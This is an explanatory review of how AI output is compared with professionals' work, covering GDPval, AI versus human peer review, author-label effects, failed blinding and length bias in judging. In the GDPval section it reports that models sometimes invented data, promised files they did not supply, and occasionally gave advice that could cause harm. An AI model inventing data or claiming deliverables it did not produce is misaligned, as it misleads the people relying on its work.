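Patwardhan and colleagues began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Within each sector, they looked for mostly digital occupations with the largest total wages. GPT-4o classified the tasks the US Department of Labor lists for each occupation as digital or non-digital. An occupation counted as mostly digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency. This gave 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. Some of these occupations still involve a good deal of physical work, which GDPval leaves out.

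Professionals then built 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all. OpenAI accepted fewer than one in ten applicants for this work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable, meaning the finished file or files the professional would hand over. At least three reviewers checked each task, and its writer revised it between rounds of review. A professional who builds a request around a piece of past work already knows what a good response looks like, which probably gives the human answers an advantage.

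The blind comparisons use 220 of the tasks, five from each occupation. Half of these take a professional five hours or less, and the longest takes 100 hours. Together they touch on 208 of the 1,470 tasks in the government's descriptions, or about 14%.

### Scores and agreement in GDPval

The judges were other experts in the same occupation. They read the request and the reference files, ranked two or more unlabelled deliverables, and explained their choices in detail. Seven models each produced three deliverables per task, and three judges assessed each deliverable, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model.

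Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons. If judgements on the same task have a correlation of 0.2, the 1,980 comparisons are equivalent to about 760 independent ones, and the confidence interval runs from about 44% to 51%. The results for single occupations are far less certain, because five tasks with nine comparisons each are equivalent to only about 17 independent comparisons. That gives a margin of error of more than 20 percentage points either way.

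The models did best on tasks that take a professional less than two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as the tasks got longer. AI's large lead in short legal answers may therefore not carry over to work that takes a day.

Human experts gave all these scores, but they were judging the models of 2025, which newer ones have since replaced. OpenAI's models had improved roughly linearly, from 12.5% for GPT-4o to 39.0% for GPT-5, which came out fifteen months later. At that pace they would have matched the professionals by about February 2026.

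OpenAI also trained a machine judge for GDPval, based on GPT-5, and opened it to the public. It agreed less with human experts about the work of capable OpenAI models, perhaps because language models tend to favour their own writing. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human judges, so anyone comparing a newer GDPval score with those of 2025 should check whether humans or a machine judged the work.

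The human judges agreed with each other 71% of the time, averaged over all the deliverables, with half credit when only one of two judges called a tie. For example, if one judge prefers the machine, a second calls a tie and a third prefers the professional, their average agreement is one third. Judges who picked at random, choosing each side 40% of the time and a tie 20% of the time, would score 52%. The machine judge agreed with the human judges 66% of the time.

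### Clues to who did the work

A long deliverable gives judges more chances to recognise its author. Patwardhan and colleagues mention habits of style, and more than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 generated also contained stray black squares. A judge who had seen a few of these files would soon have learned to look for the squares.

The machine's work is sometimes harder to recognise. *MedCaseAgent* (2026) tests a system that writes reports on patients with rare diseases. Thirty-two clinicians with at least five years' experience of reviewing such reports each read five pairs. Each pair contained one report by the system and one published in a journal, both based on the same case material. The clinicians preferred the system's report more often than the published one. They also guessed which report was the system's, and 26 of the 32 were right about no more than three of their five pairs. Random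 guessing would be expected to produce the same number of such clinicians. But a clinician with a 60% chance of identifying the system's report in each pair would get four or more right only about a third of the time, so the test could easily miss a modest ability. The clinicians also appear to have guessed the author before choosing the better report, which may have affected their choices.

### Why the machines lost, and how badly

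Patwardhan and colleagues grouped the GDPval judges' explanations by theme. The most common reason Claude, Gemini and Grok lost was that they did not follow the instructions. Gemini and Grok often promised files they did not supply, ignored the reference data, or used the wrong format. GPT-5 followed instructions best and lost mainly because of formatting. Claude did particularly well on appearance, such as slide layout, and GPT-5 on accuracy. All the models sometimes invented data or miscalculated.

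Some of these faults were easy to fix. The researchers wrote general instructions that told GPT-5 to turn its finished files into images and inspect them before submitting. The share of cases in which it inspected its files rose from 15% to 97%. The black squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and the model's win rate rose by five percentage points. The judges were right to penalise the black squares, since a client would care about them too. But part of GPT-5's deficit came from careless handling of files, which is weak evidence of how well it understands accounting or law.

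The researchers also asked other experts to review deliverables that had lost to a professional's when GPT-5 produced them. These experts judged about 29% unfit for use, including roughly 3% that they called catastrophic, meaning the work would do real harm, such as by giving a wrong diagnosis or advising fraud. In 23% of cases they disagreed with the first judge and preferred GPT-5's work. The remaining 48% or so were usable but weaker than the professional's.

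GPT-5 lost about six comparisons in ten, so the catastrophic cases come to nearly 2% of its work. The researchers did not report the same check on professionals' losing deliverables, so there is no human rate to compare this with. The check also could not find dangerous mistakes in deliverables that had won. This gap is serious for long work, because a judge may prefer the more thorough report without noticing a wrong dosage in it.

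### Machine and human reviews of 124 manuscripts

Peer review, in which researchers assess a colleague's manuscript before publication, tests judgement more directly than most office tasks because a reviewer has to decide which of a paper's weaknesses matter. Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard University compared human and machine reviews in a paper dated 28 October 2026, which has not yet been peer reviewed.

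EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) reports that the 124 manuscripts came from rapidPeer, a service run from Harvard that gives social scientists feedback before they submit to a journal. Ten manuscripts had two human reviews and the rest had one, for 134 human reviews in total. Experts in each field chose the reviewers. The service paid the reviewers and told them that good work could lead to more work. Of 74 authors who answered a survey, 65 rated their review's quality as high or very high. These reviews are a stronger human baseline than ordinary journal reviews, which are mostly unpaid.

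Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed every manuscript, running about twelve web searches each time. King and Worthington used two kinds of judge to compare its reviews with the human ones, and the two sets of results deserve different weight.

The machine judge was GPT-5.5, from a different company. It saw each pair in both orders, and a choice counted only if it was the same both times. It preferred Claude's review in 132 of the 134 pairs and gave inconsistent answers in the other two. One of the paper's figures appears to show 134 wins out of 134, and the paper does not explain the difference. Reversing the order rules out a bias towards whichever review comes first, but not a general bias among language models towards machine-written prose, which would produce a result this lopsided.

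Three former journal editors also judged ten randomly selected pairs of reviews each, without knowing who had written them. They preferred Claude's review in 26 of 30 judgements, or 87%. If the judgements were independent, the confidence interval would be about 70% to 95%. Even if they were only as informative as ten independent judgements, the lower bound would be about 56%. The preference is therefore hard to attribute to chance, though the three editors may share a taste for a certain kind of review.

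But neither the editors nor the machine judge had read the manuscripts. Musgrave, in *The Machine Starts*, a newsletter essay about the study, argues that this made the study a test of the reviews' form rather than their scholarship. A review might complain that a manuscript doesn't control for income when it does so in an appendix, and an editor who has only the review would see a sharp and specific criticism. The judges also had to apply rapidPeer's own criteria. Musgrave thinks these reward covering every point, whereas the best human reviewers pick out the few that matter most. He reached these views partly by having a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, review the paper. He found its criticisms good, though not a substitute for human judgement.

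King and Worthington did check reviews against the manuscripts in a separate audit, which partly answers Musgrave. It found that 57 of the 1,039 assessments in the AI reviews were wrong (5.5%), against 152 of 956 in the human reviews (15.9%). However, the AI reviews in this audit were a different set, which Claude had written without web access. An assessment counted as wrong only if the manuscript contained evidence against it, and assessments that nobody could verify stayed in the total as if they were sound. A reviewer who made vague remarks would therefore have a low error rate. The audit is good evidence that Claude misread manuscripts less often than the human reviewers did, but it cannot show whether Claude raised the right issues.

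King and Worthington helped to create and run rapidPeer, so the result went against their interests. King told Times Higher Education (*AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’*) that they had expected to find a good case for human reviewing, and that the service would now have to change. They suggest that some journals could stop routinely using human reviewers and instead have an editor read the paper, an AI review and the author's reply to that review. The study provides little direct support for this proposal, since it did not look at editors' decisions or at how authors revised their work.

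### Judging each criticism separately

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had scientists read each manuscript and judge the separate criticisms in its reviews. The researchers note that comparing verdicts is a poor test because human verdicts are unstable. When two committees at the AI conference NeurIPS independently reviewed some of the same submissions, each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Two reviews can also reach the same verdict for different reasons.

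The researchers used 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, mostly *Nature Communications*, whose original manuscripts and human reviews were public. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro each reviewed the manuscripts, with access to any supplementary files and code. Forty-five scientists, matched to the papers by subfield, spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms.

The scientists first decided whether a criticism was correct and clear. If it was, they rated its significance from 0 to 2. If it scored above 0, they decided whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. A criticism counted as "fully positive" if it was correct and clear, scored 2 for significance and had enough evidence. The scientists also picked the best and worst human review of each paper and said which AI reviews were at least as good. The table gives averages across papers, except for the last column,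 which shows how often the scientists thought an AI review as a whole matched or beat the best human one.

| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0–2) | Enough evidence | Fully positive | Whole review at least as good as the best human's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% | – |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% | 48.6% |
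| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% | 30.3% |

About one in seven of GPT-5.2's criticisms was wrong or unclear, compared with one in thirteen for the best human. But when the AI reviewers were right, their criticisms tended to be more significant than the humans'. This advantage depends on the ratings of significance, which were the hardest to make. Two scientists who rated the same criticism agreed on its significance only 60% of the time.

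Kim and colleagues say that the verdicts on whole reviews closely track the ratings of single criticisms. Both put the three models in much the same order, but they differ on how the models compare with humans. GPT-5.2 had a clearly higher share of criticisms rated fully positive than the best human reviewer, yet the scientists thought its whole review was at least as good for slightly under half of the papers.

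This is probably in large part because the researchers limited each AI review to five criticisms, while human reviewers could write as many as they liked. The scientists gave 544 fully positive ratings to criticisms by the best human reviewers and 259 to GPT-5.2's. An author who received the human review would have had more bad criticisms to read, but also about twice as many good ones. Using the best human reviewer adds to the difference, because the scientists picked that person with hindsight from the same reviews they were comparing.

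The same trade-off affects reviewing tools. Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) offers one based on the study and reports that 95.5% of its criticisms meet the scientists' standards, against 59.8% and 57.6% for two competing services. But it makes only about five criticisms per paper, while the competitors make about 11 and 19. Allowing it up to 15 gave the best balance between quality and coverage. These figures come from the tool's developers.

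The scientists also seem to have known which reviews came from machines, since they answered survey questions about each AI reviewer separately. They would have recognized the AI reviews by their format anyway, because each criticism opened with a headed claim, followed by quotations from the manuscript and comments on them. Human reviewers had no such template, which may explain some of the difference in the scores for evidence.

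### Weaknesses that a whole-review comparison can hide

A judge who picks the better of two reviews may never mention the errors in the winning one. Kim and colleagues could see such errors, and they identified 16 recurring weaknesses in the AI reviews that human reviewers did not share. Three of these caused most of the wrong criticisms: the models did not know the accepted methods of a subfield, lost track of material spread across a long paper and its supplements, and exaggerated minor problems. An editor who has not read the manuscript would have trouble spotting any of these three.

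Comparing reviews in pairs also cannot show how much the reviews repeat each other. Using another language model to match the criticisms, the researchers estimated that two AI reviewers made the same point in about 21% of the possible pairings of their criticisms, against about 3% for two human reviewers. Replacing one human reviewer with an AI would barely reduce the variety of criticism an author receives, since an AI reviewer raised about 27% of another human's points and a second human raised about 26%. Replacing all three humans would reduce it more, since three AI reviewers together commented on 83% of the things that human reviewers had commented on but made only 46% of the same criticisms. The author would then be worse off even if each AI review won its comparison with a human review.

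About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms were points that no human reviewer had raised, and the scientists judged 82% of those correct. These were somewhat less likely to be highly significant than the points that humans had also raised.

The error rates here look worse for AI than those in the Harvard study, where the AI made about a third as many errors as the paid reviewers. The models in this study were older, and the two studies counted errors differently. The Harvard audit looked for contradictions with the manuscript, while here a scientist in the same subfield could reject a criticism because nobody in the field works that way. On this stricter test, the AI reviewers fell between the best and worst human reviewers.

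### Why other studies of peer review disagree

Scalene (2026), a newsletter about peer review, quotes the findings of PRAIB, a comparison of five language models with human reviewers. The models wrote longer and more complex reviews, rated papers too generously, and often missed specific weaknesses that the humans noted. PRAIB concludes that the models are unsuitable as wholesale replacements for human experts, which is close to the opposite of what King and Worthington suggest.

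Part of the disagreement comes from treating the human review as an answer key. A model then loses marks for every human point it misses and gets no credit for a valid point that no human made. The results of this method also vary greatly. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026), a study of 20 submissions in computer architecture, found that reviews by Claude Opus 4.7 recovered an average of 85% of the points in the human reviews, compared with the 46% that Kim and colleagues found for three AI reviewers. But the study used ten AI reviewers, which raise more points than three would, and Opus 4.7 itself decided which points matched.

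Researchers can get a better answer key by planting errors in a manuscript. GeekWeek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, a Polish news report, describes a preprint that repeated a 2008 experiment, this time with language models as the reviewers. In the original, researchers hid flaws, such as a faulty method of assigning patients at random, in reports of clinical trials, and 607 reviewers found 27% of the flaws. Claude Opus 5.5 found 96%, and the weakest of the 15 models found more than half.

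The gap overstates the difference in ability. Nobody had told the reviewers in 2008 to list every error, so many may have stopped once they had found one bad enough to reject the paper. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, called the comparison somewhat unfair because a language model does not stop looking. Stopping early may be sensible for a reviewer who only has to advise on whether to publish, but it does little to help an author who wants to fix the paper.

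James Zou, a Stanford researcher, says in Stanford HAI's *AI's Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer* that AI is valuable for finding errors and gaps but limited in judging how significant research is. The high significance scores in the study of single criticisms do not contradict him, because a reviewer can notice that a missing control group matters without knowing whether the research question was worth asking. None of these experiments tested on its own the ability to judge whether a question is worth asking.

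### Finding the task, asking questions and answering for the result

In a GDPval task, somebody has already decided what needs doing, collected the files and written clear instructions. Experts rated 89% of the requests as well specified. Professionals often have to work much of this out for themselves, and Patwardhan and colleagues tested whether GPT-5 could do the same. They cut the requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out the missing context. The researchers report new work only from GPT-5, so the experiment does not show how much worse professionals would have done with the same cuts.

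GDPval leaves out tasks that require communication with other people or depend heavily on unwritten knowledge of a workplace. Professionals, however, normally ask about a request that is unclear. An accountant who asks one good question at the start may save a client from paying for the wrong report, but a comparison of finished reports gives no credit for that. The comparisons of peer reviews have a similar limit, because someone had already chosen the manuscript and the reviewer, and no editor could ask the reviewer how serious a problem was.

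Somebody also has to take responsibility for the work, which usually means checking it. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated what this does to the time a machine saves. Suppose a professional has the model try the task once, checks the result, and does the work personally if it is not good enough. If the model takes time $M$, checking takes $R$, the professional takes $H$, and the model's win rate is $w$, the expected time is

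$$T = M + R + (1 - w)H$$

For GPT-5, $M$ was about 4.5 minutes, $R$ was 109 minutes, $H$ was 404 minutes and $w$ was 0.39, which gives a total of about 360 minutes. GPT-5 worked 90 times as fast as the professional, but using it this way made the whole job only 1.12 times as fast. With GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of the time, the job took longer than it would have without the model. The method breaks even at a win rate of about 28%.

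The estimate assumes that the professional can recognise a bad deliverable. This is harder outside a blind comparison, because someone who uses the machine to avoid doing the work has no human version to help them notice what the machine left out. The formula also doesn't account for catastrophic mistakes that get past the check.

On the same figures, a machine that won every comparison would make the job only about 3.6 times as fast, because the person responsible would still spend 109 minutes checking each result. An employer could save that time by dropping the check, but a high win rate alone doesn't justify that, because it doesn't measure how often the machine's work would cause serious harm.

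## Experiments that change the label, the wording or the length

In the comparisons of professional work and peer reviews, the machine's answer differed from the human one in content, length, layout and style, so the judges' preference could have come from any of these. To measure the effect of one factor, such as the author's name, a researcher changes only that factor and keeps the rest of the answer the same.

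### True and false labels

Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University varied the author label on short stories. According to Infobae's *Textos de IA o escritos por humanos* (2026), 1,682 adults each read one of six stories. People wrote three of them, and ChatGPT wrote the other three, each on a similar theme to a human story. The researchers told readers, sometimes falsely, that a person or an AI had written the story. Readers then rated the story's quality and how absorbing they found it.

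ChatGPT's stories scored higher on both measures. Labeling a story as human-written also raised its scores, whether ChatGPT or a person wrote it, according to Digital Trends' *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher*. ChatGPT's stories with a human label scored highest.

False labels let the researcher separate two effects that true labels mix together. Suppose the machine's story is better by $Q$ points on the rating scale, and a human label is worth $L$ points. With true labels the machine leads by $Q - L$, and with the labels swapped it leads by $Q + L$. If those leads turn out to be 2 points and 8 points, then $Q$ is 5 and $L$ is 3. (This assumes that a human label is worth the same to both authors.)

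The experiment is better evidence about the effect of labels than about the difference between human and AI authors. Each story appeared under both labels, so differences between stories cannot explain the label effect. The comparison of authors depends on three stories by humans and three by AI, and other stories might have given a different result. The experiment also had no third group of readers who saw no label, so it cannot show whether the human label raised ratings or the AI label lowered them.

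*Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) measured the effect of labels on judgments of literary texts. A human label shifted human judges' preferences by 13.7 percentage points and machine judges' by 34.3. A 13.7-point shift would have turned GPT-4's 60% win rate against the newspaper ethicist into a loss. The labels also led judges to reverse their criteria, counting the same feature of a text as a strength under one label and a weakness under the other. For moral advice, Meincke and colleagues found an effect about half as large, with true labels lowering GPT-4's share of choices by roughly seven points.

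In most experiments on creative writing, an AI label has lowered readers' ratings. Raj, Berg and Seamans (2026) ran sixteen such experiments with 27,491 participants. In some, according to PsyPost's *people consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, people rated ChatGPT's poems and stories for quality, creativity and enjoyment. University of Michigan's *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* (2026) reports that participants found identical writing less authentic and less enjoyable when they thought AI had helped to produce it. An older experiment, described in University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024), also found that an AI label lowered ratings, whether a person or ChatGPT had written the story. ChatGPT's stories were then nearly as good as the human ones. In the Villanova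 experiment they were better, but readers still gave lower ratings to writing labelled as AI.

Labels also affect how people rate advice to patients. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* reports an experiment in which online participants rated replies from physicians and from a chatbot under true and false labels. The participants rated the chatbot's replies as more empathic, more trustworthy and of higher quality than the physicians'. They also rated a reply as more empathic when they believed a physician had written it, and gave the highest empathy ratings to chatbot replies labeled as a physician's.

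It may be partly reasonable for readers to let a label affect their judgment. A patient who cannot check a reply learns something useful from a physician's name, because physicians have training and can lose their licence. Weisberg suggests that readers of fiction look for authenticity, which is arguably part of what they value in a story. But a researcher can't use either reason to judge whether the machine's words are better, so a comparative test hides the names.

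The label's effect also depends on who is judging. In the Villanova experiment, people with a more favourable attitude to AI gave higher scores to stories labelled as ChatGPT's. A panel of AI enthusiasts might therefore show a much smaller bias against the AI label, or even a bias in its favour. A researcher who has to use labels, for instance because a regulator requires disclosure, should measure the judges' attitudes to AI.

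### When judges recognise the machine

Hiding the names does little to blind a comparison if readers can tell from the prose whether a person or an AI wrote it. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired nine people to read English non-fiction articles and say whether a person or a language model had written each one. Each machine-written article had the same title and subtitle as a human-written one and was about as long.

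In the first experiment, four of the readers never used language models for writing. They flagged 57% of the machine articles but also 52% of the human ones, barely better than chance. The five who often used language models for writing flagged 93% of the machine articles and 4% of the human ones. Over five experiments, the majority verdict of these five was wrong on one of the 300 articles, although nobody had trained them or told them when they made mistakes.

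The inexperienced readers were almost as confident as the experienced ones, averaging 4.0 out of 5 against 4.4, so a judge's belief about whether she can spot a machine is a poor check on blinding. The inexperienced readers treated any fancy word as a sign of AI and expected people to make fewer grammatical mistakes than machines. The experienced readers knew which words the models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament", and looked for formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings. They also noticed that human journalists keep writing "says", while the models vary it with "notes" and "explains".

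Russell and colleagues found one reader who was excellent at spotting AI text and then recruited four more with similar experience, but five people are too few to show how common this ability is. One of the five caught only 17% of the articles by o1-pro, a newer model than the others in the study. All five were also looking for machine text, whereas someone comparing legal advice may be concentrating on the law and not notice it. But many professionals now use language models at work, so a researcher can no longer assume that removing names keeps a panel blind. Infobae reports that familiarity with AI helped the Villanova readers identify AI stories, while experience with fiction did not. Researchers should ask judges how often they use language models and how well they know the subject.

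Blinding failed almost completely in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a comparison of ChatGPT and physicians on questions about medicines. Evaluators at three levels of experience recognised 69, 70 and 70 of the 70 chatbot replies. They rated the physicians' replies higher, but because they could tell which replies were the chatbot's, the result cannot show how much of the physicians' lead came from better advice and how much from the evaluators' opinion of chatbots.

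The clinicians who compared rare-disease reports in *MedCaseAgent* seem to have been much less able to recognise the machine, though the test could have missed a modest ability. It counted the clinicians who were right about at least four of their five pairs. Counting correct guesses over all 160 pairs would have been more sensitive. Case reports follow a fairly fixed format, which probably hid the system's habits. Some clues remained, since four language models identified the system's reports 64% of the time on average.

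### Asking for guesses after the ratings

The researcher should wait until judges have made every choice before asking them to guess the author, because asking after the first pair would make them look for machine prose in the second. The researcher then shows the pairs again and asks which answer came from a machine, how sure the judge is and what gave it away. The judges' reasons may reveal something easy to fix in the next study, such as a file format.

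The researcher then calculates the win rate separately for comparisons in which judges guessed correctly which answer was the machine's and those in which they guessed wrong. Suppose judges make 200 comparisons and the machine wins 105, or 52.5%. It won 63 of the 140 comparisons in which they guessed right (45%) and 42 of the 60 in which they guessed wrong (70%). If judges were marking down whichever answer they took for the machine's, its win rate without that bias might be around 57.5%, the midpoint of the two rates.

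However, judges with no prejudice could produce the same numbers if they guess "machine" because they dislike an answer, as may have happened in the experiment by Garcia and colleagues. They would then tend to guess right when the machine's answer was weak and wrong when the human's answer was weak. A gap between the two win rates is therefore a warning that blinding may have failed, and the midpoint only roughly indicates the damage.

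If researchers label answers as human or AI at random, a judge's opinion of an answer cannot influence its label. A cheaper option is to have separate people guess which answer in each pair came from the AI, and then check whether the AI wins less often on the pairs they found easy. This also keeps the judges' preferences from affecting the guesses. But the AI answers that are easiest to recognise may also be the worst, so a lower win rate on those pairs could reflect either bias against AI or the quality of the answers.

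Wrong guesses can bias a result as well. Darth Sahara's *ChatGPT обошёл людей в эксперименте на качество рассказов* (2026), a Russian news report on the Villanova study, describes two follow-up experiments in which readers saw a human story and a machine story on the same theme. In one, 52.0% of 481 readers correctly identified which story was which, a result consistent with guessing. In the other, only 39.9% of 424 readers did, which is clearly below chance given a margin of error of about five points. Most readers in that experiment noticed some difference between the stories but took ChatGPT's for the human one. If they also favoured whatever they believed a person had written, failed blinding would have helped the machine.

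Even a score near 50% does not prove that judges were blind. Half of them might have been confidently right and half confidently wrong, and then nearly everyone would have judged with an author in mind. This is another reason to ask judges how sure they were.

### Unequal length in replies to patients

The best-known example of unequal length is *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers et al., 2023), which used 195 questions from a public forum where physicians answer strangers. Health professionals compared each physician's reply with one from ChatGPT, without being told which was which, and preferred ChatGPT's in 79% of their judgements. But ChatGPT's replies averaged 211 words and the physicians' 52, so the judges may often have preferred a full reply to two or three hurried sentences.

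The study of empathy labels repeated this comparison and examined what the replies contained. The chatbot's replies gave more medical information and emotional support. They praised patients for seeking help, encouraged them to follow up, and seemed less hurried. Much of that takes more words, so some of the extra length was useful to the patient.

Newer models have kept a large advantage over this kind of human baseline. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, assessors rated replies to health questions on Reddit for ten qualities. More than 90% of their ratings were favourable on nine of the ten qualities for Gemini 2.5 Pro and on seven for GPT-5. For replies by users whom Reddit tagged as physicians, at least 45% of ratings were unfavourable on nine of the qualities. These physicians were again answering strangers on a forum, so we can infer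 little from the gap about what a doctor would tell her own patient.

Longer answers are not always judged better. The chatbot's replies to questions about medicines had a median of 186 words, against 77 for the physicians' replies, but did worse. The evaluators recognised nearly all of the chatbot's replies, so a bias against chatbots may have hidden any advantage from length.

### Three remedies for length and polish

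The simplest way to control for length is to match it before anyone judges the answers. Nov, Singh and Mann (2023), in *Putting ChatGPT’s Medical Advice to the (Turing) Test*, took ten questions from patients' records and asked ChatGPT to use about as many words as the human reply. Because this also limits what the machine can say, researchers can learn more by running the comparison twice, once with matched lengths and once with no length limit. The difference shows how much of the machine's lead depends on writing longer answers, though not whether the extra words are substance or padding.

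Matching answers for length also fails to hide who wrote them. Russell and colleagues matched their articles for length and topic, and experienced readers still recognised nearly all the machine-written ones.

A second remedy is to rewrite both answers in one style. The mildest version only deletes statements that reveal the author. In *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, researchers told ChatGPT to answer 100 German patients' questions as if it were a physician, and removed phrases such as "I am an online chatbot". This is worth doing, but it doesn't change the style of the prose.

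Heavier rewriting doesn't reliably hide that a machine wrote the text. In one experiment, Russell and colleagues had the machine-written articles paraphrased, and their five experienced readers detected almost as many as before. In another, they gave o1-pro instructions meant to make its articles sound human. One reader missed all of these articles, but the readers' majority verdict was still right on every one.

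Rewriting can also change what an answer says. A language model that tidies a physician's reply may add a missing warning or soften a firm recommendation, and a human editor may do the same to the machine's reply. To guard against this, the researcher can ask someone who does not know the purpose of the study to list the reasons and recommendations in each answer before and after rewriting. The researcher can then discard any rewrite for which the lists differ. The original answers should stay in the study. If the machine's answers beat the human's in the original wording but not in the common style, and the content has stayed the same, the machine's lead came from style.

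The third remedy leaves the answers alone and adjusts for length afterwards. If $w_M$ and $w_H$ are the lengths of the machine's and the human's answers, a logistic regression fits the machine's chance of winning, $p$, as

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta\,(w_M - w_H)$$

Here $\beta$ measures how strongly extra words are associated with winning, and $\alpha$ is the advantage the machine would have at equal length. If $\alpha$ is zero, the machine would win half of the equal-length comparisons.

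Controlling for length can remove real quality along with style. Suppose judges care only about the number of sound reasons in an answer, and every reason takes 30 words. The machine usually gives four reasons in 120 words, while the person gives two in 60. Because length rises with the number of reasons, the regression attributes the machine's whole lead to length and sets $\alpha$ to zero. An analyst might wrongly conclude that the judges were impressed by length itself.

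Adjustment can also remove too little, because it corrects only for features that researchers measured. This may have happened in the study of law professors.

Researchers can avoid both problems by changing the length of an answer themselves. They add 60 words of repetition to an answer and show the short and padded versions to different judges, each paired with the same competing answer. Since both versions make the same points, any rise in the padded version's win rate comes from its length. They can also run the test in reverse by shortening the machine's answer without dropping any of its reasons.

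### Trained writers and general readers on the same pairs

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, gave the same pairs of literary excerpts to 28 writers from leading US master's programmes in creative writing and to 516 college-educated readers recruited online. Three of the writers and about twenty of the general readers judged each pair.

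The task was to write up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors, such as Margaret Atwood or Han Kang. The trained writers wrote the human excerpts, for $75 each and with no time limit, but never judged their own. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, including twenty samples of the author's work. In separate forced choices, judges picked the excerpt that was better written and the one that was closer to the author's style. For the style choice, they could also see a passage by the real author.

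The researchers then bought the complete works of 30 living authors from the list and fine-tuned GPT-4o, training a separate copy on each author's books. They left out the passages that the excerpts were meant to emulate. The table shows how often the machine won before and after fine-tuning.

| Judges and question | Machine's win rate with instructions only | Machine's win rate after fine-tuning |
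|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, quality | 27% (20–35%) | 58% (52–63%) |
| General readers, quality | 57% (55–59%) | 70% (68–72%) |
| Trained writers, closeness to the author's style | 29% (22–35%) | 74% (68–79%) |
| General readers, closeness to the author's style | 51% (49–53%) | 80% (78–82%) |

The paper's main figures are odds ratios, which look much more extreme than ordinary odds. Each is the odds that a judge chose the machine divided by the odds that the judge chose the human. In a forced choice the two odds are inverses, so the ratio is the square of the ordinary odds. For example, a win rate of 74% means odds of about 2.85 to 1 but an odds ratio of about 8. The paper describes the trained writers' original preference for human prose as six- to eight-fold, but in ordinary odds it was less than three to one.

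Before fine-tuning, the result depended on who judged, as trained writers clearly preferred the human writing while general readers narrowly favored the AI's on quality. Weisberg suggests that readers like AI stories because they are easy to read, which may explain part of the difference, since trained writers may value more demanding prose. The general readers' result fits a *New York Times* quiz that Chakrabarty and colleagues mention, in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages.

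Pangram, a commercial program that detects AI text, flagged 97% of the machine excerpts written from instructions alone but only 3% of those written after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the trained writers were much less likely to choose excerpts that Pangram scored as machine-written, while the general readers hardly penalised them. After fine-tuning, most of that penalty disappeared.

The trained writers may have recognised the machine's prose and marked it down for that reason, or they may have disliked the features that made it recognisable. They had reasons to be hostile, since they had written the competing excerpts and AI threatens their profession. But a statistical analysis found that three measurable features of style, chiefly the density of clichés, accounted for about a quarter of the link between Pangram's scores and the writers' choices. Clichés are bad writing whoever produces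 them, so adjusting for them would remove a real fault from the comparison. Fine-tuning changed both the quality of the prose and how recognisable it was, so it cannot separate the two explanations. Putting false labels on the fine-tuned excerpts could separate them, because any prejudice against machines would then affect the writers' judgments of prose that gives no clue to its author.

The before-and-after figures also cover different material, because the first column includes 50 authors and three models, and the second only 30 authors and GPT-4o. A fairer comparison, made separately for each of the 30 authors, shows a median gain of 34 percentage points for closeness to the author's style and 13 for quality, with some gain in quality for 24 of the 30. So the reversal is real for most authors, but it required a version of the model trained for that purpose. The trained writers' 58% for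 quality is also less certain than its interval suggests, because there were only 30 fine-tuned excerpts, one for each author.

### Which way the biases push

Judges, especially lay judges, mostly favour the machine's answers for their length, polish and readability. They mostly favour the human's answer when the machine's is labelled as AI, or when they recognise its prose as a machine's and distrust it. But a judge who mistakes the machine's answer for a person's may rate it higher, and a judge who likes AI may rate it higher because of the label.

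Blinding removes only the label. Experienced users of language models can still recognise the machine's answer, and readers can still prefer the longer and smoother one. Trained writers and general readers also still judge answers differently, because they have different ideas of good writing.

These biases can be present even when the win rate is near 50%. If length adds eight points to the machine's win rate and recognition takes eight away, the result looks the same as that of a fair comparison between equally good answers. A panel that used language models less might give the machine a clear win on the same answers.

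## How far judges agree, and whether a machine can stand in for them

Even judges without these biases disagree about many pairs, because it is hard to tell a good answer from a slightly better one. How often they agree gives a rough estimate of how often each is right.

### From agreement to accuracy

Suppose that one answer in every pair is truly better, and that each judge independently picks it with probability $p$. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

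$$A = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

If judges do better than chance, this means that

$$p = \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

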